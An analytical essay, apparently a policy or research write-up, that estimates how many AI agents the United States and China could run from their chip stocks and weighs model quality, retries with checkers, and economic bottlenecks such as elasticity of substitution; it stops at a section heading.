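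China looks stronger in counts of chips than in counts of compute. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). The two totals are close, but they don't account for how much work each chip can do. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. When a ratio of three or four to one is given without a unit, it is often a count of chips.

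Mismatched dates are harder to spot, because each number can be correct by itself. Sales are growing so fast that comparing an American total from late 2026 with a Chinese total from 2025 could nearly double America's apparent lead. The different dates may appear only in the footnotes.

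## Turning chips into a number of AI workers

One formula converts a stock of chips into a number of AI workers:

agents running at once = chips × share used for deployment × utilization × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a country has a million recent AI chips. Half of them run finished models for users, and on average these work at half of their full capacity. At full capacity each chip writes 1,000 tokens per second for all its agents together, and one agent uses 50 of those. These are illustrative round numbers, and they give:

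1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 5 million agents

Agents can work around the clock. If 5 million of them run for all 168 hours of the week, they work as many hours as 21 million full-time employees working 40 hours each.

### Finding values for 2026

The best evidence on the share of computing power used for deployment is OpenAI's roughly even split between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, research and training took more than half. A whole country's share is probably lower, since many AI chips don't run agents. That share may be rising, though, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate.

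*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, predicts that leading companies will use a shrinking share of their chips to serve customers. Dean expected the leading developer to cut that share from 28% in 2026 to 13% by late 2027 and to run far more experiments. An estimate of the whole AI workforce should also include the agents that do research inside the company, which Dean expected to use 4% of its chips in 2026 and 6% in late 2027.

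Utilization can mean the fraction of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that goes to useful work, which Epoch AI puts at 5% to 30% for inference. It can also mean the share of a realistic maximum load that users' requests fill over a day. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, assumes 50% for this second measure because cloud services need spare capacity for busy hours. The 1,000 tokens per second in the example is already a realistic maximum, so the second measure applies. An analyst who also multiplied by 5% to 30% would count the same losses twice.

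Output per chip varies the most. Epoch AI's estimates for the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 work out to about 5,900 tokens per second per chip for requests of 8,000 tokens, 1,800 for requests of 25,000, and 150 for requests of 128,000.

Researchers disagree about which length is typical for agents. Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens as the average for coding requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent on many kinds of chips. In its tests with one large model, half the requests exceeded 88,000 tokens and a tenth exceeded 272,000. But most of each request repeats text that the chips have already processed, and the chips can reuse more than 95% of the stored results. Epoch AI modeled every request as new, so its figure for long requests is probably too low for real agents. The example's value of 1,000 falls between the medium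 and long cases.

Users of leading models got about 30 to 60 tokens per second in the spring of 2026. A company can choose a different speed, but this changes how many agents its chips can run, so two headcounts are comparable only if the agents run at similar speeds. Dean calculated that a thousand specialized chips of a kind he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Choosing the faster speed would reduce total output by a factor of about 15.

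### Measuring agents per chip directly

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replaces the last two factors with one measurement, the number of agents a chip can serve. The firm recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects. It replays these sessions on the hardware and adds agents until the responses become too slow. The simulated agents also wait for their tools, for a median of about a second according to the firm's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

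The first tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion weights. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. The example assumed 20 agents per chip, but its million chips would run 14 million agents at the GB300 rate and 350,000 at the H200 rate. Nvidia gives the minimum speed as 30 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20, so the exact test conditions are unclear.

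The true gap between the two chips may be smaller than measured. Nvidia tuned the GB300's software for the test, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement. But the H200's smaller memory is a real handicap.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two newer chips, which helps explain why memory matters so much. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but it could hold about twice as much of the agents' earlier text, 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. The model's weights take up the same space on both chips, so all the extra memory is free for agents. SemiAnalysis found that the H200 served a few agents well but became unreasonably slow with many.

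### From agents to full-time workers

The step from 5 million agents to 21 million workers assumes that an agent does as much work in an hour as a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a set of software tasks for which it knows how long people take. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on those that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens per second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens in an hour, so it would do between 11 and 108 minutes of human work in that time. That changes the estimate of 21 million workers to between 4 million and 38 million. This range applies only to tasks the model can do. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens.

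Anthropic said in September 2026, as CNN reported the following month, that about 950 of its agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work for one person. The search would have occupied about 48 chips at 20 agents per chip, or about 680 chips at the H200's rate of 1.4. The 5 million agents in the example are more than 5,000 times as many as Anthropic used.

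Everyday use by employees is lighter. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Epoch AI infers from this that each employee used about a million output tokens per day. At 50 tokens per second, one agent would take about five and a half hours to produce that many. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend $300 a day on tokens, enough to run slightly more than one agent around the clock on a leading American model.

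### How far the total can move

With the same million chips, the number of agents can change a thousandfold depending on the other values:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share used for deployment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Utilization | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 150 | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Agents running at once | 90,000 | 5 million | 94 million |
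| Full-time workers, by hours | 380,000 | 21 million | 400 million |

The true number is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because every factor would have to be off in the same direction. The high estimate of output per chip also applies to short requests, which are unusual for agents.

Published estimates differ just as widely. In October 2025 Epoch AI asked how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, and began by estimating the company's daily token output in two ways. The first used the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for inference. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, so these chips could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that came to 20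 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then divided OpenAI's daily token output by the number of tokens a person uses in a working day. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The METR tasks imply 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, or only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, would give only about 100,000.

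Epoch AI's median works out to 15 workers per H100-equivalent in use. The example gives 42 workers per Blackwell chip in use, or about 17 per H100-equivalent, since each Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The ranges are wide, so the close agreement is partly luck.

01.me estimated that the whole world had 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone. One of its methods starts with the roughly $90 billion a year that AI companies earn from their services and calculates how many digital employees that would pay for. This measures the AI work customers buy, which might be much less than the chips could do.

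In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of memory chips from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many AI chips the industry can make. They found that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. They warn that slow data center construction could delay this.

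Older forecasts also gave large numbers. Dean predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, though a table in the same forecast gives 600,000. The lower number would equal 30 million people thinking around the clock. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "billions of automated scientists and engineers and technicians", but the chapter on the contest with China gives no calculation for this number. With the middle values above, a billion full-time workers would require about 48 million Blackwell chips, 14 times as many as existed at the end of 2025.

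### Why the ratio moves less

Most of this uncertainty cancels out in a comparison between two countries. Suppose one country has 9 million chips and the other has 1 million. They can run 810,000 and 90,000 agents if the low values apply to both, or about 850 million and 94 million if the high values do. The ratio is nine to one in both cases.

The absolute numbers still matter for judging the stakes, because a lead of 720,000 agents would add little to the American labor force, while a lead of 750 million would be several times its size.

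The ratio of American to Chinese agents changes only when a factor differs between the countries, as model size can. In May 2026 the developer of Kimi K2.6 charged $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Kimi sold close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token cost almost four times as much to produce. If all American agents ran on a model like GPT-5.5 and all Chinese agents on one like Kimi K2.6, a lead of nine to one in chips would become about 2.4 to one in agents.

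American companies could reverse this by running smaller models too, so the lower ratio would partly reflect their choice to have fewer but better workers. The difference in size has also narrowed. Kimi K3, released later in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Quilici and colleagues place it in the same range as Anthropic's largest models.

Differences in chips push the ratio the other way, because American companies can buy the newest ones freely. In the Artificial Analysis test, the GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as the H200, but it counts as only about 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent of GB300s therefore ran about 16 times as many agents as each H100-equivalent of H200s. If the United States had only GB300s and China had only H200s, a ratio of nine to one in H100-equivalents would become almost 150 to one in agents.

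No real stock of chips is so one-sided. American companies still use many older chips, Chinese companies rent new ones abroad, and a smaller model would suit the H200 better. Li's growth figures imply a milder effect worldwide, with agents per unit of 8-bit compute rising by about three quarters in a year. Artificial Analysis's first results cover only Nvidia and AMD chips, so they don't show how many agents a Huawei chip can run.

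Serving software can matter as much as the hardware. Quilici and colleagues compared two ways of running the same model on the same Nvidia chips. One divided the memory among the chips, so a returning agent was often sent to a chip that had none of its earlier results. The chips could reuse only 29% of the stored text, compared with a theoretical 96%, and total output was 40% lower than with the better setup. If Chinese companies served their models twice as efficiently as American ones, a nine-to-one American advantage would shrink to 4.5 to one.

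An efficiency lead of that size may be hard to keep, because much of the serving software is open source. The *AgentX* project alone prompted more than 70 improvements to public tools, which companies in both countries can use. But developers tend to tune this software for the newest chips first, which puts a country with older chips at a further disadvantage. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's older generation ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody had concentrated on optimizing it.

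### The chips left over after research

The two countries may also divide their chips differently between research and deployment. Parrack's ratio of 17 to one comes from subtracting equal amounts of research compute from unequal totals, 9 units and 1. The result depends heavily on how much China spends:

| Research compute in each country | Left in the US | Left in China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
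| 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 12.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 41 to 1 |

The ratio rises mainly because China loses workers, while the American workforce hardly changes. The result also depends heavily on the starting ratio. If we count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the United States starts with about 5.3 units for each Chinese one, and the same subtraction raises the ratio to 9.6 to one.

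In Parrack's case, the United States would use less than 6% of its compute for research. It could choose to do this under a deliberate slowdown, but American companies now use more. If the American stock of 16 million H100-equivalents is 9 units, then 0.5 units is about 890,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using almost that much for research and training at the end of 2025. If the five developers that Epoch AI tracks all divided their compute as OpenAI did, they would together use about 1.7 units for research and training. That would leave the United States with 7.3 units to China's 0.5, a ratio of between 14 and 15 to one. These are upper limits on the number of agents, because some of the remaining chips in both countries do other work.

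The ratio stays at nine if both countries use the same share of their compute for research, but drops below nine if the United States uses a larger share, even though Parrack calls nine "something of a floor".

Each country has reasons to vary how it splits its compute between training models and running them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, treats this split as an investment decision. Using more compute for training increases the range of tasks that AI can do, while using more to run models increases the number of digital workers available for those tasks. A country that can copy its rival's models needs less compute for training. If Chinese companies copied American models and used 0.1 of their 1 unit of compute for training, while American companies used half of their 9, the United States would have 4.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.9, a ratio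 of five to one.

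## Weighing better workers against more workers

Counting agents treats them all as equal. Effective AI labor is the size of the AI workforce, adjusted for how well and how fast its members work. To estimate it, we need to know how many copies of a weaker model do as much as one copy of a stronger model. That number is barely more than one for easy tasks, but for some hard tasks no number of copies is enough.

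### Intelligence or numbers

Anthropic ranks model intelligence above the other three fronts of competition it identifies (domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) because it expects the abilities of the best models to shift power the most, and because better models win more customers. It says a government can deploy some new military capabilities within weeks of a model acquiring them. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, China does not match the major American advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Until then, China would have no copies that could do the new work, so the ratio of American to Chinese copies would not matter for that work.

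Parrack puts more weight on the lead in compute than on the few months' lead in models. Both authors want the United States to keep its chips, but they disagree about how much a few months' lead in model quality is worth. Parrack assumes equally good models to get the figure of nine times as many workers, so the figure doesn't settle this question. According to Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas.

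### How far behind Chinese models are

The latest measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which only their owners can run. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before the measurement, and its successor led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

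Most other estimates are higher. Epoch AI tracks Chinese models and open-weight models on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers a single field. The writer Dan Wang gives an overall estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

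| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task length, open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability, open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
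| Freedom Frequency | Leading Chinese and American companies, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | 8 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for public questions, intentionally or not.

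Comparisons of open-weight models can also miss the best models on both sides. American companies may have stronger models they haven't released, and Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

Most estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, though the same gap can look tiny as a percentage. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. A difference of a few percent in test scores can still take months to make up, and it doesn't measure how much less work the weaker model can do.

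### A task with 50 steps

Small differences in reliability become large over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent must get every step right, and a mistake in one step does not affect the chance of another. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step then has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of finishing the task correctly.

If a perfect checker examines each finished attempt, the agent can simply start again after a failure. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of success:

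| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing the task | Average attempts needed | Copies that equal one 99% copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 97% | 21.8% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 117 |

With this checker, extra copies can make up for a small gap in quality but not a large one. With nine copies of the 97% agent, at least one succeeds 89% of the time, which is better than one copy of the 99% agent does. With nine copies of the 90% agent, at least one succeeds less than 5% of the time.

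Retries help little without a checker. Nine copies of the 97% agent may produce one or two correct results, but nobody knows which, and a result picked at random is right only 21.8% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps if the mistakes are scattered, but copies of one model often tend to make the same mistake, which is then likely to be the most common answer.

Real checkers fall between these cases. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, about 97% of the results it accepts from the 99% agent are correct. The share is 85% for the 97% agent and 9% for the 90% agent. More attempts would produce more accepted results, but the same share of them would be wrong.

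The timing of the checks matters just as much. If a perfect checker examines every step and the agent can repeat a failed step at once, the 90% agent needs about 56 steps to finish the task, only 10% more than the 99% agent, which needs about 51. A company that can break its work into small, checkable pieces can therefore use much weaker models.

### Experiments with repeated attempts

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far extra inference compute could replace training compute. Where answers were easy to check, a developer could cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but each task would then need about a million times as much inference. Where answers were hard to check, a developer could cut training compute by at most a factor of 10, with roughly 30 times the inference. Because a developer trains a model once but runs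 inference on every task, replacing training with inference makes sense for a few very valuable results but not for millions of routine ones.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave an open-weight DeepSeek model 300 real problems from public software projects, which came with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with either of two leading American models, at less than a third of the cost.

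The results also show that attempts are far from independent, because the model could solve some problems easily and others hardly ever. If every attempt at every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, 27 attempts would have solved about 99% of the problems.

Brown and colleagues also tested a small model on mathematics problems, without a reliable way to recognize correct answers. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the extra attempts barely helped them pick out the correct answers. The accuracy of their selection methods, such as majority voting, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

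Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that weaker models more often wrote incorrect programs that passed a limited set of tests. Generating more attempts can't remove these errors, so a weak model may never match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, however many chips it uses.

Checking each step has worked much better. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a small, cheap model solve a puzzle that takes more than a million moves to transfer 20 disks between pegs. Several copies voted on each move until one answer was clearly ahead, and the system finished without a mistake. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy and every move had one correct answer, whereas few jobs can be divided into steps so neatly.

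A model behind the frontier can still do a lot when success is easy to recognize. In tests from 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Converting months into copies

Mozilla's measurements allow a lag in months to be converted into a rough number of copies. The length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, at the same success rate.

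If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of a task, we can calculate how many attempts the weaker model needs for each attempt by the stronger one:

attempts needed = (1 ÷ the stronger model's chance of success)^(ratio of task lengths − 1)

| Lag | Ratio of task lengths | Stronger model succeeds 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
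| 4.4 months | 1.74 | 1.08 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 months | 2.74 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 55 |

These numbers are probably too favorable to the weaker model because they assume a perfect checker and independent attempts. Still, they show that the current gap hardly matters for work the best models already do well but matters a great deal for work at the limit of their ability.

The United States has both more copies and better ones, so the two advantages multiply. With a lag of 4.4 months, a nine-to-one lead in copies becomes a lead in completed tasks of 9.7 to one for tasks that American models complete 90% of the time, and about 15 to one for tasks they complete half the time. If American companies ran models so large that their lead in copies fell to 2.4 to one, as in the earlier comparison of model sizes, their lead in completed tasks would be between 2.6 and 4 to one.

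In its summary, Mozilla describes a sharper boundary, with both open-weight and closed models able to do tasks of less than eight hours and neither able to do tasks of more than twelve. The better model makes a difference only for tasks between those lengths. This range moves upward as models improve, but Mozilla finds that the length of task that open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. In practice, the gap has not closed so steadily, because each new closed model widens it again.

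### Cost per completed task

Buyers often compare models by their price per token, but what they really need to know is the cost of a finished piece of work:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

Suppose the 97% agent from the example costs $1 per attempt and the 99% agent costs $4. If checking is free, the weaker agent costs $4.59 per completed task and the stronger one $6.61. But if a person must spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the weaker agent costs $27.50 and the stronger one $14.90. Expensive checking favors the more reliable agent because each failed attempt uses the checker's time as well as chip time.

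According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one. If an attempt takes the same number of tokens with either model and checking is free, the open-weight model is cheaper as long as it needs fewer than 1.67 attempts for each attempt by the closed model. If the open-weight model lags by 4.4 months, the two cost the same on tasks that the closed model completes half the time. The open-weight model is cheaper on easier tasks and more expensive on harder ones.

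The assumption about tokens often fails. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A model with a low price per token can therefore have a high price per task. Prices also include profit, so chip time per attempt is a better measure than price of how much work a country can get from its chips.

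### Which work rewards numbers and which rewards quality

More copies are worth most when the work divides into short pieces and good results are easy to test for. Examples include fixing software that has thorough tests and searching for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Another is routine office work with few steps, such as copying data from invoices, where even a weaker model rarely fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take over more of this repetitive work. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of agents working in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for a leading closed model. With scores that close, a country with twice as many agents would get almost twice as much done.

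Better models are worth more when mistakes are hard to notice or there is only one chance, as in legal advice, negotiation and factory design. Nine mediocre legal opinions can't replace a good one, and someone would still need to know the law to choose between them. In Mozilla's comparison, the largest gap is in professional work graded by experts, where Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating, meaning experts would prefer the leading model's work about 63% of the time. The gap can be much wider for long documents. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

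Some tasks are also entirely beyond a weaker model. Brown and colleagues gave an older family of small models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming contest problems, and the models solved none of them. For such tasks, more copies don't help until the model improves. This kind of gap in ability is why Anthropic is concerned about who first gets a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself.

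Such a monopoly has usually been short. SemiAnalysis compared the scores of open-weight and closed models over several years and found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The stronger model's owner gains a lasting advantage only if it can use those months to do something that still matters after rivals catch up, which might include patenting a drug but not writing reports faster.

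Interconnects describes the market as a balance between two forces: the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A country that is always six months behind may miss a large part of the value if most of it lies in the newest tasks, but may lose very little if most of it lies in ordinary work.

### The case for cheap and adequate labor

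Most jobs don't require exceptional intelligence. A correctly processed insurance claim is worth the same whichever model processed it, and a company that can automate a million claims cheaply may gain more than one that solves a few hard research problems. Models that are good enough for such work have become very cheap. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months.

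Chinese companies have done well in this part of the market. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers may care more about price than most. But Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also thinks the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

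This strategy may suit China, whose government strongly emphasizes using AI throughout industry. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously and has warned about faster Chinese adoption. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centers around the world on older chips and offer cheap, "good enough" models.

The weakness of the argument is that cheap labor still needs chips. American companies can also download open-weight Chinese models, and could run many more copies of them than Chinese companies can. American developers also sell smaller models. If adequate models are enough for most work, the country with more chips has an advantage in that work too. China would need to use its smaller AI workforce better, for example by giving it more useful tasks or putting it to work while American agents sit idle.

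### Scarce chips reduce both

A shortage of chips makes it harder both to build a good model and to run many copies of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why falling costs don't remove the first disadvantage. Better chips and algorithms let more developers afford to train a model of a given quality, but they also let the richest developers train a better one. The largest investors may therefore stay ahead even as each ability spreads to more developers.

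China also can't easily use extra inference to make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates imply that a developer with a ninth of its rival's training compute would need roughly 24 to 81 times as much inference per task to match it. That extra inference would run on the chips that export controls make scarce. Chinese companies have stayed closer to American ones than this suggests, partly because they can learn from American models instead of discovering everything themselves.

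China must therefore choose how to divide its chips between research and deployment. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and uses half of them for deployment, while China has 1 unit. If China spends 0.6 units on research, it stays 4.4 months behind and has 0.4 units left to run agents. If it spends only 0.2, it falls 8 months behind but has 0.8 units left. The effect of research spending on the lag is an assumption here, but the example shows what China would be trading:

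| American lead in completed tasks | China spends 0.6 on research | China spends 0.2 on research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks American models complete 90% of the time | 12 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% of the time | 62 to 1 | 309 to 1 |

China does better on routine work by running more copies of a weaker model, and on the hardest work by spending on research. For tasks in the middle, the two choices work equally well.

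## Working out what an additional AI worker is worth

An AI worker that finishes a task adds to a country's output only if someone can use the result. If an electric motor company's agents can design a new motor every day but its factory can switch models only twice a year, nine times as many agents would add almost nothing to its earnings. A drug company may have too little laboratory space to test the molecules its agents propose, or may have to wait for a permit to start a trial. A bank's managers can read only so many reports, and they may not trust an agent to approve loans. Agents can't analyze data that nobody has collected, and most of what they design takes energy to build.

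AI workers need factories, laboratories, energy, data, permits, human attention and trust to produce anything of value. If a country adds AI workers faster than it adds these complements, each new worker is worth less than the last.

### A formula for bottlenecks

How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Economists usually build it into a constant-elasticity production function. With two equally weighted inputs, the function is:

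output = (½ × AI labor^ρ + ½ × other input^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose a country starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and then multiplies its AI labor by 9. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/9 + ½), or 1.8. Adding more AI labor shrinks the 1/9 toward zero, so at this elasticity no number of AI workers can more than double output.

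| Elasticity | Output with 9 times the AI labor | Output with unlimited AI labor | Value of one more AI worker at 9 units, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5 | Unlimited | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | Unlimited | 33% |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.2% |

The last column shows what an additional worker is worth. At an elasticity of 0.5, a worker added when the country already has nine units of AI labor raises output by only a twenty-fifth as much as one added at the start. Doubling AI labor to 18 units would raise output from 1.8 to 1.9. Doubling the other input instead would raise it to 3.3, so a country in this position should build factories before it buys more chips.

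### Evidence that some work is hard to replace

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's cost disease to AI. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, including many services, grow. Work that is essential but hard to improve may therefore limit growth, even if AI makes other tasks very cheap.

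Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat every task in the economy as a "weak link". If production needs every task, total output can't exceed the output of the remaining task, even when the output of all the others is unlimited. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Nobody has measured this number directly, so they start from published estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than these estimates.

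They also point to what companies spend on computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become vastly cheaper. Yet the share of income that goes to computers in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown.

The model gives a simple formula for the most that automation could add if a group of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

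output compared with before = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

The share is the part of the economy's income that these tasks earn now. Software earns about 2%, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy. Making cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

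The same model can also value a lead in headcount. Suppose AI workers multiply the amount of cognitive labor by 2 in China and by 18 in the United States, a factor nine times as large:

| Elasticity | Rise in Chinese output | Rise in American output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 100% |

At the elasticity Jones and Tonetti prefer, the United States would get only about 4% more from its much larger AI workforce than China would from its own.

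Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation suggests that automating new tasks matters more than adding machines. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the economy would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. By analogy, a country may gain more from agents that can do something new than from nine times as many agents doing what they already do. The 87% estimate depends on knowing which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got that information by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

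*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reaches a similar result by dividing the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Physical things such as arms, trucks and excavators change the world, and intelligence reduces waste in how they are used. A smarter controller can raise a car plant's output, but it can't run the machines beyond their mechanical limits. Once there is no waste left to remove, further intelligence adds nothing, which the paper calls saturation.

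Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which they borrow from estimates for machines and labor in American manufacturing because nobody has measured the one they need. In the two-input example, an elasticity of 0.6 caps output at 2.8 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times at 0.3. Both papers therefore predict a limit on output, but the limits differ widely, and both depend on elasticities that economists estimated for something else. Kording and Marinescu add that computers and the internet never contributed more than about one percentage point a year to growth. That record may be a poor guide to agents, since a person had to operate nearly every computer.

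Weak links limit production more than they limit destruction. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage. An attacker may therefore gain much more from an additional AI worker than a manufacturer does.

### Evidence that AI can replace other work

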